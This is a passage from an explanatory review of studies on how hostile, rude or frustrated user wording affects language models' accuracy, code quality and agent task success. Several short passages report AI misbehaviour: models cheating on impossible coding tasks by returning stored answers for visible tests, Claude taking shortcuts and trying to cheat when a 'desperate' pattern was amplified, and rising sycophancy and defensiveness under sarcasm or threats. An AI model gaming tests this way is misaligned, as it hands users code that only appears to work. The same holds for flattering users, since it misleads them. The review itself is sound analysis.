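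The email produced the clearest drops in scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly worse with it on GPQA. Meincke and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had responded to the email instead of the question. Both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro dropped sharply for the same reason. These failures are real, but they are weak evidence about hostility, because the email adds a second document, addressed to someone other than the model, and leaves it unclear whether the reply should deal with the email or the exam question. A friendly email about scheduling might cause the same confusion. A researcher could test whether the threat mattered by sending the same email without the sentence about shutdown.

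The story about the mother's cancer produced the largest improvement, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost ten points. That prompt also calls the model an expert and stresses checking its work, and either could have helped. Meincke and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of one model.

Scores on some individual questions changed far more than the averages, rising by up to 36 points or falling by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a prompt can help on one question and hurt on another, and that there is no reliable way to predict which. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model answers each question correctly half the time, its scores on two sets of 25 trials with the same prompt will differ by 28 points or more on about one question in 15. Across thousands of combinations of question, model and prompt, many gaps of that size would appear even if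 no prompt had any effect.

The Wharton results don't contradict the large losses in the 570-question test, because Meincke and colleagues used milder threats and did not test insults. "I will report you to HR!" is closer to a joke than to a death threat. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, lost two points under Dobariya and Kumar's threats and showed no significant change under Wharton's. Both results suggest that threats have little effect on that model.

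### Newer models

All the models in these three studies are now old or were inexpensive when tested. The newest models with published multiple-choice results appear to be Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro and MiMo-V2.6 Flash. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested them in October 2026, along with four other models that accept speech directly.

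Luo and colleagues used a language model to turn exam questions into spoken scripts, and then to rewrite the scripts so that the speaker sounded frustrated and impatient, without using insults or threats. A typical rewrite ends with "just answer with the letter, nothing else". A speech program then read both versions aloud in the same voice. To keep the task the same, the researchers discarded 47 of 400 items because the frustrated version had lost something, such as the answer options, and had three experts check the rest.

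The table shows degradation in percentage points when both versions used a calm voice, so only the wording differed. It covers 85 questions from MMLU-Pro and 84 from GPQA Diamond.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | −9.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −1.2 | −6.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 6.1 | 3.6 |
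| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 2.4 | −2.4 |

Each question is worth about 1.2 points, so all but one of these figures amount to five questions or fewer. Frustrated wording lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of six of the eight models, which might indicate a small negative effect, but on GPQA half of them improved. Luo and colleagues also included mathematics problems and instruction-following tests. Averaged over all four kinds of task, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.9 points for Doubao to a gain of 2.6 for MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.6 points from its score of 84.2% with neutral wording.

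The models could evidently detect the frustration. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues asked each model to ignore the words and label the tone of voice. When a calm voice read frustrated wording, the models still labelled between 40% and 75% of the clips as frustrated. The stable scores are therefore good evidence that impatient wording does little harm to these models, but they do not show what an insult or a death threat would do.

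Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, asked eight models, including some larger recent ones, to rate from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. The rudest prompts were only blunt, such as "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations." Zhang and Li measured agreement with human assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Compared with neutral prompts, the rudest ones raised kappa by only 0.001 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.011 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Kappa fell by 0.023 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it wrote more than twice as much reasoning.

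### Do larger models resist hostility better?

In several of these tests, the stronger model's score fell less. GPT-4 held up better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained slightly under threats that lowered the cheaper Flash Lite's score by 6.7 points. These results don't establish that the problem disappears as models grow.

The stronger models also start with higher scores, however, which could produce the same pattern. A model that gets 90% of the questions right probably has few answers uncertain enough for a prefix to change. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 89.4% and Flash Lite at 70.9%. On questions hard enough to lower Flash's score to 70%, it might be just as sensitive to threats as Flash Lite.

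GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5-nano allow a fairer comparison because their neutral scores on the 570 questions are almost the same, at 81.3% and 82.4%. Threats lowered GPT-4o's score by two points and ChatGPT-5-nano's by 11. A ceiling effect can't explain a difference that large, but model size might. ChatGPT-5-nano is very likely the smaller model, though OpenAI does not publish the size of either. It is also newer and had different training, including different safety training, so this one pair of models can't show whether size explains the difference.

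Zhang and Li's grading task also avoids the ceiling, because agreement with the human assessors was only moderate, with kappas between 0.33 and 0.50 for neutral prompts. Size did not seem to protect models from tone, since most of the small models changed no more than the larger ones. Under the rudest prompts, agreement changed by 0.006 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.001 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about as little as for larger models in the same families. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose agreement rose by 0.054. It rose by almost the same amount with extremely polite prompts, because both tones made the model's overly generous grading stricter.

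Results are similar for models with published sizes. Zhao and colleagues put their angry prefixes, some of them rude, before questions from six test sets. Three are multiple-choice tests on medicine, common sense and everyday social situations. The models included Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion. Accuracy usually changed little for either. Results varied most on the social questions, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On the medical questions, no model's accuracy dropped suddenly when the prefix changed from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry".

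Frustrated wording also had little effect on the two smallest models in Luo and colleagues' study, which have about 7 billion parameters each. They scored 31.3% and 22.5% over the four kinds of task with neutral wording, and 0.6 and 0.2 points lower with frustrated wording. Neither score was near the maximum, but a model that already gets most questions wrong has few correct answers to lose, so these small drops are weaker evidence of resistance than they would be for a model scoring 60%.

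Two studies of social pressure rather than rudeness also found that resistance did not steadily improve with model size. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much models respond to cues that invite sycophancy. The largest model it tested, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive on average, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Several mid-sized models lost much of their accuracy when the user claimed authority, while some smaller ones scored about the same with and without pressure.

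Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to hostility. A better test would give each of several sizes of one model family a set of questions on which it scores about 70% in the neutral condition. The models would then have similar room to gain or lose, and comparing their scores under the same insults and threats would show whether the larger ones are more resistant.

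## Does rudeness reduce the quality of code and other open-ended answers?

In the largest test on code, threats made five freely downloadable models solve fewer short coding puzzles, but had no clear effect on their repairs to real software. In another study, sarcasm lowered the average code rating of three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, by about half a point out of ten. There is little good evidence that rudeness makes written explanations worse.

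A one-letter answer shows only whether the model was right. After an insult, a model explaining quantum entanglement might skip a step, defend itself or flatter the user, and a model writing a program might leave out the code that handles bad input. Researchers can see these changes only in open-ended answers, which are harder to grade.

The most objective way to measure code quality is to run the code against a set of tests, because the user's tone can't affect the scoring. But a program can pass the tests without doing its job. *Under Pressure* (2026) uses impossible tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time without loops. A model can respond that the task is impossible, or it can cheat by writing a program that returns stored answers for the visible test lists. Hidden tests with other lists detect this cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*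 (2026), pressure multiplied the odds of cheating on impossible coding tasks by 1.76, which would raise a 50% cheating rate to 64%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 3.07, so the true effect may be tiny. Pressure can be civil, so this result doesn't show how insults affect cheating.

Human graders can judge whether an explanation is clear or a reply is defensive, but they are slow and often disagree. Many studies therefore use a judge model, which reads the reply, usually with the prompt, and rates it on a scale such as 1 to 10.

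### Threats and working code

*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several styles of persuasion on 1,055 Python puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. The neutral prompt was a single sentence asking for a solution. In the threatening prompt, the user ordered the model to complete the task, said they would be watching, and warned of "very negative consequences" if the work fell short. A second version replaced the watching with a review afterwards. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 32B and a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek trained to reason.

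A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Both threats lowered correctness compared with the neutral prompt (corrected p = 0.002 and 0.03). The largest effect on correctness that Deaconu and colleagues report is a Cohen's *d* of 0.25, meaning that two averages differed by a quarter of a standard deviation. For pass-or-fail results, that is at most 12.5 percentage points. An automatic scanner also found more potential security problems in code written after threats.

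Prompt length probably doesn't explain the drop in correctness. The threatening prompts were several times longer than the neutral one, but the flattering and inspiring prompts were long too, and neither significantly lowered correctness.

Deaconu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same puzzle, splitting a string into dictionary words with as few letters left over as possible. The program written under threat is wrong. They describe the one written for the neutral prompt as correct, but it has a bug too. Given "abcd" and the words "cd" and "abc", it reports two leftover letters, although using "abc" leaves only one. The example is therefore poor evidence about threats, and it shows how easy it is to miss a mistake in a plausible program.

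The same five models also tried to fix 485 bugs in real projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified. The style of the prompt had no significant effect on correctness (p = 0.45). However, measurements on these tasks changed by an average of 27% from one run to the next, compared with about 1% on the puzzles. The significance tests used only one run, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

These results apply to threats in a fairly formal style. Deaconu and colleagues deliberately kept emotional language out of their prompts, so none of them contained insults or swearing. They also left out commercial models such as Claude and GPT. The blog post *Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?* offers some indirect evidence about Claude. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to emotion words. When they strengthened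 the pattern for "desperate", Claude took shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. But the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly, so the result doesn't show that a threat or an insult would have the same effect.

### Sarcasm, threats and Claude Opus 4.6

Jagannathan and Mirchandani combined results from three models: Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models of early 2026; Alibaba's Qwen 3.5; and CodeGemma, an older and much smaller coding model from Google. Neutral prompts had the highest average correctness, at 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. The abstract gives the other results as relative changes, which the table converts into points.

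| Tone | Relative change | Change in points | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | – | 5.88 |
| Threatening | −1.5% | −0.09 | 5.79 |
| Polite | −4.7% | −0.28 | 5.60 |
| Sarcastic | −9.0% | −0.53 | 5.35 |

The abstract gives no average score for rude prompts. It must have been below 5.88, since neutral prompts scored highest, but it could have been anywhere from just under the neutral score to well below the score for sarcastic prompts.

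More hostile tones don't always reduce correctness more. Polite prompts reduced it three times as much as threats did, so hostility can't be the only cause. Sarcasm may reduce correctness the most because it obscures the request. A model that interprets "Lovely work, as always" literally may treat the broken code as correct. Words irrelevant to the task could explain part of the loss under both politeness and sarcasm.

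The changes in manner look much larger. Sarcasm raised sycophancy by 82.5%, politeness raised it by 36.4%, and threats made the models 52.9% more defensive. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. If sycophancy was also rated from 1 to 10, an 82.5% increase could be a barely noticeable rise from 1 to about 1.8, or a rise from 5 to about 9.1, which would make a moderately agreeable assistant highly sycophantic.

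It is also unclear how much of this applies to Claude. The abstract doesn't give separate results for the three models, so an average drop of 0.53 points could mean that each model lost about half a point, or that CodeGemma lost 1.6 points and the other two lost nothing. The abstract omits the number of tasks and trials, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval, and the 0.09-point loss under threats could easily be chance.

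The abstract does not identify the grader either. Tests normally produce a pass or fail, or a share of tests passed, so a 1–10 scale suggests that people or a judge model rated the code. Such ratings can reflect that a working solution is clumsy, but the grader's own reaction to the tone could also affect them.

### Politeness in English, Hindi and Spanish

Mehta and colleagues studied explanations and advice rather than code. They built PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts across 20 subject areas, with 100 prompts for each of five tones in each of three languages (English, Hindi and Spanish). A language model drafted the prompts, and fluent speakers revised them. The tones were friendly requests, deferential requests ("I'm sorry to bother you, but…"), bare commands, challenges and condescension.

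They sent the prompts to five models, each under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after polite turns and after impolite turns. This gave 22,500 replies. Software then scored every reply from 0 to 1 on eight qualities:

- coherence, based on how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning
- clarity, the share of sentences that a grammar program accepts
- depth, based on how varied the words are within each topic
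- responsiveness, based on how well the reply matches the prompt
- context retention, based on how similar the reply is to earlier questions
- absence of toxic language
- conciseness, the number of distinct ideas divided by the length
- readability, based on the length of words and sentences

The composite score is the plain average, (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*₈) / 8. None of these eight scores measures correctness, so a fluent, well-organised explanation with incorrect physics could score higher than a correct but awkward one.

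The table shows the composite scores in English, averaged over the three conditions.

| Model | Friendly | Deferential | Bare command | Challenge | Condescension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.567 | 0.615 | 0.636 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.612 | 0.622 | 0.643 | 0.567 | 0.598 |
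| Llama 3 | 0.585 | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.613 |

Mehta and colleagues call Llama the most tone-sensitive model in their abstract, with a range of 11.5%, but their table shows larger ranges for two other models. DeepSeek's best score is 13.4% above its worst, and GPT-4o mini's is 12.2% above. Llama also did best when users challenged it, so its sensitivity doesn't mean that rudeness made it worse.

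Bare commands are the closest thing to a neutral condition. They scored an average of 0.628 across the five models, compared with 0.609 for condescension and 0.599 for challenges. Friendly requests scored lowest, at 0.595. The differences between tones were not statistically significant in English (p = 0.21) or Hindi (p = 0.49).

The Hindi scores are also less reliable because the toxicity program was trained on English comments. It rated Claude's Hindi replies to bare commands with no earlier conversation as 55% toxic, compared with 9% for the matching English replies. Claude is unlikely to have been abusive in replies about photosynthesis, so the program probably misjudged the Hindi, which would lower the Hindi composites whatever the models wrote.

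Tone had a clear effect only in Spanish (p < 0.001), where the two rude tones, challenges and condescension, scored 0.068 and 0.045 points above friendly requests. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to a preference for direct speech in Spanish. But 0.060 of the 0.068 comes from one of the composite's eight measures, depth, on which challenges averaged 0.56 and friendly requests 0.08. A polite request in Spanish seems unlikely to remove almost all of an explanation's depth, so the measure is suspect. Even with depth included, neither rude tone scored significantly higher than a bare command.

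### The effect of earlier turns

Many users become rude only after something has gone wrong, so the tone of the earlier conversation may matter as much as the tone of the latest prompt. The next table gives the English composites for each kind of conversation history, averaged over the five tones.

| Model | No history | Polite history | Impolite history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.591 |
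| GPT-4o mini | 0.575 | 0.620 | 0.611 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.563 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3 | 0.613 | 0.639 | 0.578 |

Every model scored higher after polite turns than after impolite ones, by an average of 0.030 points (p = 0.02). Llama scored 9.5% lower after impolite turns and GPT-4o mini only 1.5% lower, which is the basis for the claim that GPT is more robust. Claude was almost as steady, scoring 1.8% lower.

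Compared with no history, however, impolite earlier turns did not reliably lower scores (p = 0.81), and GPT-4o mini and Claude scored higher after them. The result is better evidence that a polite history helps than that a rude one hurts. History had no significant effect in Hindi or Spanish.

Mehta and colleagues also argue that a rude history makes models less sensitive to the tone of the next prompt, an effect they call "tonal inertia". Their own significance test does not support this in any of the three languages. In English, the p-value for the interaction between history and tone was 0.95.

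Even the benefit of a polite history is uncertain, because about two-thirds of the English difference again comes from the depth measure. The paper lists context retention among the main losses after rude turns, but in its detailed scores, retention is slightly higher after rude turns (0.616) than after polite ones (0.607).

The detailed English tables also contain errors. With no history, the printed composites for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek are higher than the averages of their eight scores, mostly by 0.04 or 0.05. In one case, Gemini has the same eight scores in two conditions but composites of 0.674 and 0.635. Only the second is the correct average, and the repeated scores look like a copying mistake. Recalculating all the averages gives 0.592 with no history, 0.594 after impolite turns and 0.624 after polite ones, so the conclusion that earlier rudeness made no difference compared with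 no history still holds.

### When the grader can see the insult

If a judge model is given the whole exchange, the insult in the prompt may change how it scores the same answer. The judge might mark down a calm reply that simply answers the question because it lacks an apology, or it might give that reply a higher score for its calm tone.

Zhang and Li found something similar when they varied the tone of the instructions to the judge. Where tone had an effect, it seemed to make the judge stricter or more lenient, but not much better at telling good answers from bad. This result is only suggestive, because an insult aimed at another model may influence the judge less than one aimed at the judge itself.

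The style of the reply can also mislead a judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and a tendency to react to emotional wording among the known biases. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives the example of a biased judge that might prefer a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the single command that would fix a network fault. According to Mehta and colleagues, Quan and Chen found that rude prompts led to shorter replies from ChatGPT. If that pattern holds, a judge's preference for longer answers would make rudeness look harmful even when every reply was correct. Even a more capable judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026).

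These biases could be large enough to matter for the coding results. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of judge model shifted sentiment ratings by up to 0.39 points on a 1–7 scale, or 6.5% of the scale's width. The 0.53-point loss under sarcasm is 5.9% of the width of a 1–10 scale. Rating sentiment differs from rating code, and a judge's bias distorts the comparison between tones only if it varies with tone. If it does, a modest bias would be enough to produce the whole sarcasm effect.

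Blind grading would keep the visible insult from influencing the judge. The researcher would show the judge the neutral version of the task with each reply, whichever prompt the model had received. Replies that mention the user's anger would still reveal the tone, so for coding tasks it would be better to show only the code. In a similar procedure used by Deaconu and colleagues, two human readers labelled the style of 350 replies without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one.

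Blinding works less well for sycophancy and defensiveness, because a judge can't tell whether "You're right" is flattery without knowing what the user claimed. For these ratings, a researcher could show the judge the same reply twice, once with the neutral prompt and once with the insulting one. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the judge. If identical programs scored 0.3 points lower beside a sarcastic prompt, only 0.23 of the 0.53-point loss would come from the coding models. Neither method would correct a preference for long replies, which is a good reason to run the code as well.

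Jagannathan and Mirchandani do not mention blind grading in their abstract. Mehta and colleagues used no judge model, but their scores were not fully blind to tone. Responsiveness compares the reply with the prompt, and context retention compares it with earlier questions, so rude wording can change both scores even if the reply stays the same. For example, a good explanation of quantum entanglement is a poor match for a prompt that begins "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement", because the explanation contradicts that sentence.

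## What happens when users stay hostile over a conversation?

User anger often makes an AI agent slightly less likely to finish a task, but unclear requests usually do more harm. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a booking system, to complete a task in several steps. In one test, hostile wording lowered task success by six or seven percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A later test on three other models found no consistent effect. In records of real chats, swearing is also associated with unsolved problems, but it's unclear which causes which.

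### Simulated customers who lose their temper

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to play a customer who needs something done, such as booking a train for two. The simulated user replies to each message from the agent, so the conversation can go wrong as a real one might.

The cooperative version of the customer stays patient throughout. The impatient version may lose its temper when the agent reports a failure, or when the agent has all the information but still hasn't finished. It then abuses the agent, threatens it or tells it to hurry up ("Stop wasting my time and just get it done!"). Each new failure or delay makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical until the end.

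Angry people may also leave out information, which would change the task. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues split each goal into separate facts and tracked which ones the simulated customer had mentioned. If the customer tried to end the conversation early, the program made it supply the rest. Another model then checked every finished conversation, and the researchers reran any in which the agent had not received all the essential information.

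A task counted as a success only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state, so a booking for three people instead of two was a failure. MultiWOZ, which covers restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, supplied 89 tasks, and τ-bench, which covers airline and shop customer service, supplied 157. Each agent attempted every task four times.

For comparison, another version of the customer sent incomplete messages. Some were very short ("Book train, 2"). In others, the customer broke off midway ("I want to res") and supplied the rest later. The table shows the percentage of successful conversations.

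| Agent | MultiWOZ: cooperative | Impatient | Incomplete | τ-bench: cooperative | Impatient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 26.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 41.0 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 21.8 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

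Impatience lowered success by an average of 5.9 points on MultiWOZ and 2.9 on τ-bench. Llama lost 15.1 points on MultiWOZ, while GPT-4.1-mini lost only 2.0, or seven conversations out of 356. Incomplete messages lowered success by 11.5 points on MultiWOZ, about twice as much as impatience, but by 1.9 on τ-bench, slightly less than impatience. Shim and colleagues think this is because τ-bench gives the agent full instructions for its tools at the start. On MultiWOZ the agent has to look them up, and after incomplete messages it more often invented settings that the tools didn't have.

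Customers who kept raising unrelated topics, and complained if the agent ignored them, lowered success the most, by 14.4 points on MultiWOZ and 7.0 on τ-bench.

Impatience did more harm when the customer's messages were also incomplete. GPT-4.1-mini lost 12.6 points on MultiWOZ when the customer was impatient and sent incomplete messages, compared with 2.0 for impatience alone and 4.5 for incomplete messages alone. On τ-bench it lost 7.4 points with the combination and less than half a point with either behaviour alone. Angry real users probably often write short, careless messages, so the combination may be the more realistic test.

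### Apologies and wasted steps

All five agents apologised far more to impatient customers. Shim and colleagues argue that this explains much of the drop in performance, because each agent had only 30 steps per conversation. A message that only apologises uses up a step, delays the task and may provoke another outburst. Llama and the two Qwen models apologised the most, and their performance also fell the most on MultiWOZ.

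It is plausible but unproven that apologies used up the time. Shim and colleagues report that 30 steps were enough to complete the tasks in every condition, which makes this explanation less likely. Rerunning the test with a higher step limit would help settle the question.

An agent that makes more mistakes also gives the customer more reasons to get angry, so GPT-4.1-mini may look resilient partly because it provoked less hostility. Comparing patient and impatient customers for the same agent is still fair, since both start with the same tasks.

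Training can reduce the problem. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It then completed 91.6% of tasks for cooperative customers and 85.1% for impatient ones, a gap of 6.5 points. When the training also included difficult customers, the gap narrowed to 3.9 points and both scores rose.

### Hostile requests to frontier models

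In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including some of the most capable of early 2026. They built 234 tasks in simulated software systems for areas such as healthcare, finance and travel. For each task, a language model wrote cooperative user messages and then rewrote them in several ways. The hostile version added impatience, blame, pressure or rudeness, and the model was instructed to keep the goal exactly the same. A separate check looked for missing information. The underspecified version left out essential details, such as a time or a name.

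To succeed, an agent had to use the right tools in an acceptable order and produce the right final result. The table shows success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Cooperative | Hostile | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 37.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.9 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 39.7 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.9 | 40.6 | 23.5 |
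| Kimi K2.5 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30.3 | 21.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.3 | 21.8 | 16.2 |

Hostility lowered the success rates of 18 of the 19 models. The average drop across all 19 was 4.4 points. GPT-5.4 completed 16 fewer tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 fewer. Only the small Llama 3.1 8B did better, completing four tasks instead of three.

Missing details did much more harm, with an average loss of about 15 points. Part of that loss may come from the test's design. The user's messages were written in advance, so an agent that sensibly asked for a missing name might never get an answer.

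Yang and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are more resilient to difficult users, but for hostility this holds only when the loss is measured relative to each model's original success rate. By that measure, the five leading commercial models lost 11% of their successes on average, compared with 23% for the seven lightweight models. In percentage points, the commercial models lost slightly more (4.8 versus 3.8) because their success rates were higher to begin with.

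These results are some of the best evidence that hostile wording can harm frontier models' performance, since the tasks were difficult and the scoring didn't depend on anyone's impression of the answer. However, every kind of rewriting lowered the average scores, and there was no comparison with a calm paraphrase of the same messages, which might also have lowered scores by a few points. All 19 models also received the same rewritten messages, so if the rewriting accidentally made a detail in one task less clear, that could have lowered many models' scores.

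The test also averaged only 1.69 user messages per task, so it measured the effect of one or two hostile requests rather than lasting hostility. Shim and colleagues' simulated customers, by contrast, could stay angry for many turns.

### The angry customer returns

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) tested three newer models with Shim and colleagues' difficult customers in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*. The customer labelled "emotional" appears to be the impatient one. Each agent attempted 50 tasks from MultiWOZ and 50 from each half of τ-bench, with five valid conversations per task. The table shows average success with a standard customer and then with the emotional one.

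| Tasks | GPT-5.4-nano | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 80.0 → 81.2 | 92.4 → 91.2 | 94.0 → 92.0 |
| τ-bench, shop | 26.8 → 37.6 | 55.2 → 49.2 | 58.8 → 60.8 |
| τ-bench, airline | 9.6 → 2.4 | 40.8 → 42.0 | 38.0 → 44.0 |

Success rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, with an average gain of half a point. Customers who sent fragmentary messages lowered success in seven of the nine, by an average of 3.6 points.

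The largest gain, 10.8 points for GPT-5.4-nano on the shop tasks, is doubtful. Only 46% of those emotional conversations passed the checks on the simulated customer's behaviour on the first attempt, compared with 86% of conversations with the standard customer. Sharma and colleagues discarded and reran the conversations that failed, and the ones that passed may have been easier for the agent.

Users' anger may have made the agents less consistent even though average success hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often an agent would succeed at the same task in all four of four conversations. This figure fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in two. For Kimi on the shop tasks, it fell from 32.0% to 16.8%, although part of that drop could be chance because there were only 50 tasks.

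In their main experiment, Sharma and colleagues used a program to search for the most damaging behaviour a believable customer might show. The program could vary the customer's personality and tone, but not the customer's goal. With the resulting customers, the share of shop tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 32.0% to 10.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 29.6% to 11.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model.

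The researchers sorted the tactics the program found into eight families, and none of them was anger or insults. The two most common on MultiWOZ were holding back details until later and referring to earlier parts of the conversation instead of repeating a fact. The program could have made its customers hostile, so the absence of anger and insults suggests that other behaviours are better at making agents fail.

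### How common is rudeness?

Searchable, a marketing-analytics company, analysed messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. It found that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory, according to a quotation in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* A count of swear words can also include words that aren't aimed at the chatbot, such as those in a song lyric or an abusive email that the user wants help answering.

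TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* cites a survey in which nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration. It also cites an earlier survey in which 67% of Americans and 71% of Britons described themselves as nice to AI. The two results are compatible, because someone who is usually polite may still swear after repeated wrong answers.

Hostility seems to be much rarer when researchers count conversations instead of people. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. It flagged difficult user behaviour in 22.6% of them, most often leaving out details. Hostility was relatively rare and appeared mainly in the later turns of long, complex conversations.

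### Does swearing make problems harder to fix?

Searchable's study of eight million messages also compared what happened after users complained, according to 24 Канал's *Почему не стоит ругать чат-ботов и как агрессия ухудшает ответы ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechRadar. By the end of the conversation, 31% of complaints with profanity were resolved, compared with 41% of calm corrections. The chatbot left 35% of the profane complaints unfixed, compared with 24% of the calm ones. About a third of each group fell into neither category.

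*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, instead gives resolution rates of 24% with insults and 35% without. Those are the same two numbers as the unfixed rates, so they are probably a mix-up.

Searchable observed what people chose to write, and people don't swear at random, so the difference may not be an effect of rudeness. Several news outlets treated it as one. 24 Канал claimed in its summary that the research proved rudeness directly makes answers less correct, and CNews wrote in the headline of *Каждый третий пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) that rude users only make things worse for themselves.

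According to 葉, 52% of hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture from the chatbot. Much of the anger therefore comes after a failure. If people swear more when a problem is difficult, profane complaints will have a lower success rate even if the swearing has no effect.

In the following invented example, a chatbot receives 300 calm complaints and 300 profane ones. It resolves 51% of the easier problems and 21% of the harder ones, whatever the user's tone.

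| Problem | Calm: resolved | Profane: resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 102 of 200 (51%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |
| Harder | 21 of 100 (21%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| All | 123 of 300 (41%) | 93 of 300 (31%) |

The totals match Searchable's figures exactly, even though tone doesn't change the chance of success on either kind of problem. The whole gap arises because two-thirds of the profane complaints concern harder problems, compared with one-third of the calm ones. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both the user's tone and the chance of success.

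Besides difficulty, the clarity and timing of the messages could be confounders. 24 Канал describes the comparison group as calm and clear corrections, so part of the gap may come from clarity. A chatbot can work out what to change from "the total should include tax" but not from "this is useless crap." The profane complaints may also come later in the conversation, after several attempts have failed.

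How Searchable measured success could also matter. Neither 24 Канал nor 葉 explains how the company decided that a complaint was resolved. If the decision relied on the user's last messages, a conversation would count as a success when a calm user wrote "thanks, that works", but might not when an angry user got the same correct answer and left without replying.

This evidence does not show that swearing is harmless. The 10-point gap is within the range of losses that Shim and colleagues measured for different agents. But in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, impolite earlier turns did not reliably lower scores compared with no history. Searchable's evidence would be stronger if it compared complaints about the same kind of task after the same number of failed attempts. Better still, researchers could take a conversation in which the model made a mistake and continue it twice, once with a calm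 correction and once with the same correction plus an insult.

### Returning abuse, or giving in

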